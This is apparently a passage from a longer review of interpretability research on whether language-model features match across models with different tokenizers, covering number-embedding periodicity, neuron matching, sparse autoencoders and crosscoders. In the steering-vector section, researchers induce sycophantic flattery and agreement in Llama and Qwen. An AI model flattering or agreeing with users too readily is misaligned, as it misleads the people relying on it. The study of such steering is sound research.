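Frequency and tokenization are hard to separate for words. Numbers are easier to control, because researchers can give a model the same sums with a different tokenizer. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study features that appear in almost every language model.

These features are periodic. In the Llama 3 tokenizer, every number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so each number $n$ has its own embedding $e(n)$. If some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 are alike in that part. Fu and colleagues detected such repetition with a discrete Fourier transform, which compares the embeddings with waves of different periods. The strength of the pattern with period $T$ is

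$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Big\lVert \sum_{n} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_{n} \sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2 \right)$$

$N$ is the number of embeddings, here 1,000. If $P(T)$ has a peak at $T = 10$, the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Mamba and word embeddings that predate transformers.

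The peaks also appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. They probably reflect people's preference for round numbers. A peak can therefore appear in many models because they were all trained on text in which 50 is more common than 51.

A stricter test asks whether the embedding makes the remainder of a division available. The remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, written $n \bmod T$, shows whether a number is odd or even when $T$ is 2 and gives its last digit when $T$ is 10. Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this remainder from $e(n)$ and corrected its accuracy for guessing:

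$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0% means the probe does no better than chance, and 100% means it is always right. For $T = 10$, a $\kappa$ of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Fu and colleagues prove that a probe needs the peak but that the peak does not guarantee a working probe. Their proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor$$

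With $T = 10$, the number 27 is at $7A + 2B$. If $B$ is tiny, all numbers that end in 7 are close together, and a linear probe can separate them from those that end in 6 or 8. If $B$ is large, 27 is closer to 26 than to 37, the ten last-digit groups interleave along the line, and the probe does little better than guessing. The total strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on $A$, so it is the same in both cases.

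This also happens in trained networks. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. A study that compared only the peaks would find the same feature in both networks.

### Addition with two tokenizers

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. One split numbers into three-digit tokens, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit tokens developed the peaks, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 worked only on that model.

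The sum $482{,}731 + 356{,}894 = 839{,}625$ shows why. With three-digit tokens, the model has to produce "839" and "625" separately. For the second of these, it must add 731 and 894, which makes 1,625, and keep only the last three digits. The 1 carries over to the other group, where $482 + 356 + 1 = 839$. In general, each output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. The split thus turns part of the task into finding a remainder after division by 1,000. Since $1000 = 2^3 \times 5^3$, this remainder also fixes the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and embeddings that represent them are useful. With whole-number tokens, 839,625 is one label among many, and the task never requires the model to separate its last three digits from the rest.

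Another possible explanation is that the model had too little training on each number, since a tokenizer that keeps every six-digit number whole needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand. A separate experiment with three-digit addition makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Every number and answer in that experiment was a single token from 0 to 999, and the model went through the roughly 500,000 possible sums about a thousand times, but the probes still did no better than chance. In one training run, the model learned to solve sums that were new to it, so it can add correctly without having these remainders in a form that a linear probe can read.

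The number base also affects which probes work. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, probes worked for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, and in base 16 none worked.

The six-digit experiment is unusually direct evidence for the artifact hypothesis. Both models had the same task, but a feature that many published models share appeared with only one of the two segmentations.

### Why models trained on text have the features anyway

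Models trained on ordinary text have these features even when they read 0 to 999 as single tokens, although the addition experiments alone would suggest otherwise. Fu and colleagues tested eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. On single-token numbers, $\kappa$ was above 98% in every model for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

Something else in the text must therefore lead models to learn them. To find it, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, always with the Llama 3 tokenizer, and disrupted either the text or the model's access to it. The last row of the table shows the three-digit addition experiment, in which the same numbers were also single tokens.

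| Training | $\kappa$ for $n \bmod 10$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Text in windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Text in windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, with frequencies unchanged | chance |
| Three-digit addition instead of text | chance |

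The model learns about last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. When Fu and colleagues removed both and kept only the token frequencies, the Fourier peaks remained but the probe failed. Switching from Muon to AdamW, an older and widely used optimizer, had a smaller effect, lowering $\kappa$ from 85.4% to 72.1%.

The tokenizer's effect on these features depends on the text and the task. When the task is addition, splitting numbers into groups of digits creates a problem that the features help solve. In ordinary text, the contexts in which numbers appear are enough to produce the features, even if each number is a single token. Changing the text or task can remove the features even when the tokens stay the same.

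The agreement among the eight published models is weaker evidence of independence from the tokenizer than it seems. Each has a single token for at least 819 of the numbers in the test, and Fu and colleagues tested only those. A model whose tokenizer splits 27 into "2" and "7" has no embedding for 27, so it could not be included. The same kind of selection reduced Vera Zúñiga's list of strings.

Fu and colleagues also tested seven of the models on numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. They applied the probe to the middle-layer activation at each number's last token, and $\kappa$ for division by 10 was at least 98% in every model. The last token contains the last digit, which is all the probe needs for division by 10. Fu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the result requires information from several tokens, because the last token does not determine the whole number. For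 division by 1,000, the probe needs digits from the preceding token whenever the last one has fewer than three digits. In that test $\kappa$ was between 88 and 99%, which suggests that the models combine some digits across tokens.

The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, and the probes predicted it no better than chance. But for most models they also failed on 7 when the number was a single token, so this result doesn't show that the models failed to combine the tokens. The remainder after division by 3 would be a fairer test, because it also depends on every digit and the probe on Llama-3-8B reached a $\kappa$ of 99.8% for single-token numbers. If the same model also represented this remainder at the last token of *482,731*, it would need to have combined information from every part of the number, wherever the tokenizer had split it.

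## Comparing features between models with different tokenizers

Comparing models only on strings that every tokenizer keeps whole leaves out the text that the tokenizers split differently. To include that text, researchers have to decide which activations in one model correspond to which in the other. When two models share a tokenizer, the tenth vector in one corresponds to the tenth in the other, but with different tokenizers, the same piece of text soon falls at different positions in the two sequences.

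The phrase *unhappiness ends* takes up 16 bytes. In this invented example, two models cut it differently:

| Model | Tokens | Cuts after bytes |
|---|---|---|
| A | "un", "happiness", " ends" | 2, 11, 16 |
| B | "unh", "app", "iness", " ends" | 3, 6, 11, 16 |

Pairing the tokens in order would match "happiness" with "app" and " ends" with "iness", and B's last token would be left unmatched. Even if both models had the same feature for *ends*, it would seem to be active in different places.

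### Averaging between shared boundaries

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers share. In the example, these come after bytes 11 and 16, which leaves two common spans, "unhappiness" and " ends". They then average each neuron's activity over the tokens in a span. If $K_t$ is the set of a model's tokens in span $t$, and $m_k$ is the neuron's activity on token $k$, the average is

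$$\bar{m}_t = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{k \in K_t} m_k$$

For the span "unhappiness", a neuron's value is the average of two values in model A and of three in model B. Each neuron in either model now has one value per span, so researchers can calculate how strongly two neurons correlate.

Averaging a neuron's activations over the tokens in each word can hide a match between models. Suppose models A and B each have a neuron for emotions that has an activation of 6 on the last token of a word such as *unhappiness* and 0 on its other tokens. If A splits the word into two tokens and B splits it into three, the average is 3 in A and 2 in B. For a word that is a single token in both models, the average is 6 in both. The two neurons detect the same property, but their averages are imperfectly correlated because the models split some words into different numbers of tokens.

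Averaging over a span can also make neurons that respond to different word pieces appear to match. If a neuron in model A responds to "un" and a neuron in model B responds to "iness", both have a positive average over *unhappiness*. A long text would usually separate them, because words such as *unlock* and *laziness* contain only one of the two pieces. But if two pieces nearly always occur together, the averages may never show that the neurons respond to different pieces.

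A byte-level model has a boundary after every byte, so it shares every boundary of any subword model, and the common spans are the subword model's tokens. In a comparison with model A, the byte-level model would have one average for the nine bytes of "happiness". In a comparison with model B, the same activations would contribute to the averages for "unh", "app" and "iness". Each comparison uses the subword model's units, so it cannot show which units the byte-level model forms. Averaging also blurs any feature that is active for only part of a token.

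### Neurons that recur across model families

Dravid and colleagues compared only subword models, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size but with different tokenizers: Pythia with GPT-2, Pythia with OPT, and OPT with Qwen2.5. They then correlated each MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, and called these matches Rosetta neurons.

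Larger models had more matches. If $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, the number of matches $R$ closely followed a power law:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons would have about ten times as many matches, so the share of matching neurons would be about a fifth as large. The same trend appeared when Dravid and colleagues kept only neurons that had counterparts in two other families.

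They ran two controls for chance matches. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When they shuffled the text positions of one trained model, between about 20 and 100 matches remained. The matches therefore depend on what the models learned and on both models reading the same text. The controls don't measure the tokenizer's effect, because no pair of models shared a tokenizer. GPT-2 and OPT could have provided that comparison, since OPT uses the GPT-2 tokenizer.

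Some of the matching neurons respond to properties that extend over many tokens. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B, matched to one in OPT, responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used this neuron alone to select JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, and about 98% of the functions selected were JavaScript. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript reached 9%, compared with 6% for random selection. JavaScript remains recognisable however a tokenizer splits it, so this is a plausible example of a feature that does not depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

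The rule matches neurons only by their activity, so two matched neurons could affect the models' outputs differently. Dravid and colleagues examined these effects within each model separately. They found that in larger models, the matched neurons' output directions pointed more strongly towards a small set of tokens, and they interpret this as a sign that these neurons become more selective. They did not test whether two matched neurons promote the same words.

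Their explanation for the missing matches is superposition, since a model can give only some of its features a neuron mostly to themselves. They assume that the importance $w_r$ of the $r$-th most important feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, and that the model distributes its limited capacity to isolate features as follows:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

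Here $s_r$ measures how cleanly one neuron represents feature $r$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit. In the solution, the number of clearly isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so the observed exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model.

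A neuron without a match is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature, because several neurons in that model may represent it together. This account can explain the missing matches without differences between tokenizers. It doesn't rule out an effect of those differences, because $\beta$ is not measured independently and the study does not vary the tokenizer by itself.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

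SAEs separate features that share neurons, which should make the comparison easier, but two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

They then looked for the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions, which detect the features, and once using the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%.

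If a study finds that 30% of SAE features match between two models with different tokenizers, the tokenizers need not be the cause. The rate could be equally low for two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds. In their baseline for GPT-2 neurons, Gurnee and colleagues instead varied the starting weights of the language models themselves. Both sources of variation affect a comparison of SAE features between two models.

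Each comparison between tokenizers needs its own baseline, with the same SAE settings and matching rule, because the 30% cannot be used as a general correction. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the dictionary grows or as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training. They also found that TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features at each position, were less consistent than SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths, as in the loss used by Cunningham and colleagues. Earlier studies of penalised SAEs with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

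Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. For example, one SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close counterpart in the other SAE. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the others.

### Whether the middle layers match best

If early layers join tokens into words and late layers turn words back into tokens, features should match best in the middle layers. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The study paired the features of SAEs from different layers by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared the two sets of feature directions with SVCCA. SVCCA reduces each set to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate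 most strongly between the sets, and averages their correlations.

The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and the deepest layer tested in the larger model averaged 0.37. Random pairings scored below 0.04, so even the early layers were more similar than expected by chance.

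This result shows that the middle layers of two models of different sizes can be similar when both read the same tokens. It does not test whether the features survive a new tokenizer, because the two models come from one family and the method holds the tokenizer constant. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching SAE features by activation correlation in this way requires a shared tokenizer.

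Son and colleagues found a different pattern when they averaged the correlations between the paired features' activations. Some of the highest values were in early and late layers, such as layer 2 of both models. One possible reason is that features near the ends of the network are closely tied to the current or next token, and both models receive the same tokens. The features' activations could then agree even if the geometry of the dictionaries differs. Comparing models with different tokenizers could test this explanation by removing that source of agreement.

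The SAEs themselves may contribute to the middle-layer peak. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. Two SAEs can therefore match less well at the ends of a network even when they describe the same activations. Researchers would need a baseline from different seeds for each layer before attributing lower scores there to tokenization.

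In the neuron study, Dravid and colleagues found matching neurons throughout Pythia, but their distribution changed with model size, and in Pythia-6.9B they were concentrated in the early layers. The study therefore does not show a middle-layer peak across different tokenizers. This doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result, because neurons and SAE features may behave differently.

### One dictionary for two models

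A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models. At each text position, it combines the models' activations into one list of feature strengths $c_i$. Each feature has a separate direction for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same list. Leaving out constant terms, this is

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i c_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i c_i\, d_i^B$$

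Earlier crosscoder studies compared models with their own fine-tuned versions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures and tokenizers. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of middle-layer activations from web text and chat conversations.

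They aligned the tokens by window expansion, an algorithm that Ognev and colleagues later described in detail and extended to more than two models. Each window starts with one token from each model. While the two texts differ, the algorithm adds the next token to the shorter one. For *unhappiness ends*, model A's first token is "un" and model B's is "unh", so the algorithm extends A's text to "unhappiness", then B's to "unhapp" and then "unhappiness". The texts now match, and the next window contains " ends" in both models.

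Ognev and colleagues use the same spans, but instead of averaging, they take the activation at the last token of each span, where the model may have assembled the word. This avoids mixing activity from different parts of the word, but it leaves out features that are active only on earlier tokens, such as "un" in A or "app" in B.

The lengths of a feature's two directions indicate whether both models use it:

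$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, while a value near 1 indicates a feature exclusive to A. However, training favours shared features because a feature that helps rebuild both activations reduces the error more. Llama's share of the combined length averaged only 0.89 among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, and was still 0.17 among the 500 most biased towards Qwen. In artificial data with known features, crosscoders also learned exclusive features later than shared ones.

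Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed a version of the crosscoder that reserves parts of the dictionary for each model. A feature in Llama's part cannot contribute to Qwen's reconstruction, and vice versa. With 5% model-exclusive features, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics. On the artificial data, this version recovered more exclusive features than the standard crosscoder but usually also misclassified more shared features as exclusive.

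The 5% is a design choice, so it doesn't measure how much the two models differ. A feature that existed only because of Llama's tokenizer should end up in Llama's part of the dictionary, but so should one that came from Llama's training data. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences in behaviour and did not separate these causes.

### Transferring steering vectors

The crosscoder also allows a causal test. Jiralerspong and Bricken first found a direction in Llama that makes its answers sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with the user too readily. They found this direction without the crosscoder. To translate it into Qwen's activations, they chose the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

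$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A)$$

Adding $v^B$ to Qwen's activations made its answers sycophantic in much the same way. The original direction's highest cosine similarity with any Llama feature was 0.38, so it was not simply a feature from the dictionary. Combinations of shared features can therefore have similar effects in two models with different tokenizers.

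This is stronger evidence than correlated activity alone, but the trait tested can appear throughout an answer, so it probably depends less on token boundaries than a feature for a particular name or word does. The test also combines several features, so it could succeed even if some of them have different effects in the two models.

### SharedSAE with four tokenizers

Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used educational web text in English and took activations at about 85% of each model's depth. The models have different tokenizers, but the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 vocabularies are based on the same OpenAI vocabulary.

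The alignment ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing, and stopped if a window exceeded 16 tokens in any model. This prevented only nine of about 11,500 chunks of text from aligning completely, seven because of scripts such as Khmer and two because of long strings of digits. For 93% of the roughly 4 million windows, all four models had one token with the same text. The main results therefore mostly describe places where the four tokenizers agree.

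Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, for example, is supposed to represent the same property in all four. During half of the training, the models choose the active features together. If $a_m$ is the list of feature strengths from model $m$, the chosen set is

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left( \sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert} \right)$$

The division keeps the model with the largest activations from determining which features are used. During the other half, one randomly selected model determines the features for all four, so that the dictionary also works when only one model runs. Each model's feature strengths are also trained to reconstruct the other three models' activations.

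When each model ran alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in its activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues identified which features each model used at 0.1% or more of the positions in a test text. The other 59% of the dictionary's features fell below this threshold in every model.

| Models using the feature | Features | Share of the features in use |
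|---|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 | 79% |
| Two or three | 1,650 | 12% |
| One | 1,144 | 8% |

All four models may use a feature regularly, but at different positions in the text. On average, 59 of the 128 features selected for each model at a given position (46%) were common to all four, compared with about three expected by chance. The shared features alone explained 72.5% of the variance, so they included many of the most important ones.

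Many of the features that only one model appeared to use were also present in the others, but were too weak there to rank among the 128 strongest. When Ognev and colleagues examined the most doubtful cases without this cut-off, only 24 features clearly responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma.

The common features are mostly not detectors for individual tokens, since only 1.3 to 1.7% of features in each model met the criterion for those. Ognev and colleagues also selected 90 features and had each one labelled separately for each model, using the examples that activated it most strongly. The four labels described the same concept for 88 of the features, 15 of which represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse. But the researchers had selected most of the features because several models used them and their activations correlated, so the sample is not random.

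### Effects and layers in SharedSAE

Features with the same triggers in different models did not always have the same effects. Ognev and colleagues strengthened a feature in each model and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for pairs of features with different numbers. The test compares strings, so it misses some agreement. For example, a geology feature promoted terms such as *sedimentary* in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Features for word fragments, however, promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

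They also steered the models with twelve features, ten of them for broader properties such as topics or styles. Setting features to twice their normal strength raised the share of continuations containing the matching concept by 30 to 42 percentage points, but made the text less coherent. Random features changed this share by at most four points. Topic features worked best, while features that detected particular tokens never changed the text as intended. These results are evidence that some broad features survive a change of tokenizer, but it remains uncertain whether features close to individual tokens do.

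Ognev and colleagues do not report the percentage of shared features layer by layer. In a smaller run, they tested how well one model's feature strengths could reconstruct another model's activations at two depths. On average, the reconstructions explained 65% of the variance at half depth and 60% at about 85% depth. This is consistent with features corresponding more closely in the middle layers, but the variance an SAE can explain also differs between layers of a single model.

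Some common features could also reflect similar predictions, because the activations come from a late layer. At 85% of a model's depth, activations already contain much of the prediction for the next token, and the four models usually have the same next token to predict because their tokenizers mostly agree on this text.

### Agreement created by joint training

Joint training can overstate how similar the models are. In SPARC, an earlier method that Ognev and colleagues tested, the median correlation of a feature's strength between models was 0.94 when the models shared one selection of active features, but zero when each model had its own selection. Many rarely active features in three of the models caused part of this drop, but the high correlation clearly depended on the shared selection.

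SharedSAE's correlation fell less, from 0.90 to 0.79, when features were selected separately for each model, but its encoders had still learned to agree during training. In an experiment with an earlier version, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each model's features reconstruct the other models' activations. The dictionary reconstructed each model's own activations almost as well as before, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Of a feature's 50 strongest positions in each model, the number shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. The activations alone therefore do not determine the stronger agreement.

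Training the dictionary from different random starting points changed the explained variance by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Its reconstructions are therefore stable, but Paulo and Belrose showed that a dictionary with stable reconstructions can still learn different features from one training run to the next.

Adding a new model after training provides a partial check. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained an encoder and decoder for a model that hadn't been used to create it. The new encoder and decoder reconstructed that model's activations nearly as well as a separate SAE, and the features chosen for it agreed with those chosen for the original models about as closely as the original models' features agreed with one another. The dictionary's features are evidently useful for describing other models. However, the new encoder also learned to use the features chosen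 for the original models, so the agreement isn't independent of training.

Separately trained SAEs avoid this problem and provide the most useful seed baseline for comparing models with different tokenizers. Ognev and colleagues matched each feature in one model's SAE with the most strongly correlated feature in another model's SAE. The median correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different starting weights. Matching the raw coordinates of two models in the same way gave 0.14.

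| Comparison | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs for the same Qwen3 model | 0.77 |
| SAEs for two different models | 0.45 |
| Raw coordinates of two different models, no SAE | 0.14 |

SAE features from different models therefore correspond more closely than raw coordinates, but much less closely than features from two SAEs of the same model. The gap between 0.77 and 0.45 is too large to come from the SAEs' random starting weights alone, although the baseline comes from only one pair of SAEs. The gap also includes the effects of architecture, training data and the models' own starting weights, so it does not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

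The SharedSAE data could help isolate that effect. In about 7% of the windows (roughly 280,000), the four models did not all have a single matching token. Ognev and colleagues report that agreement changed little with token frequency, type of word or position in the text, but they do not compare these windows with the others. If equally common words shared fewer features when the tokenizers split them differently, segmentation would be a likely cause. Equal agreement would support the independence hypothesis at the ends of words, but not for features active on a word's earlier tokens.
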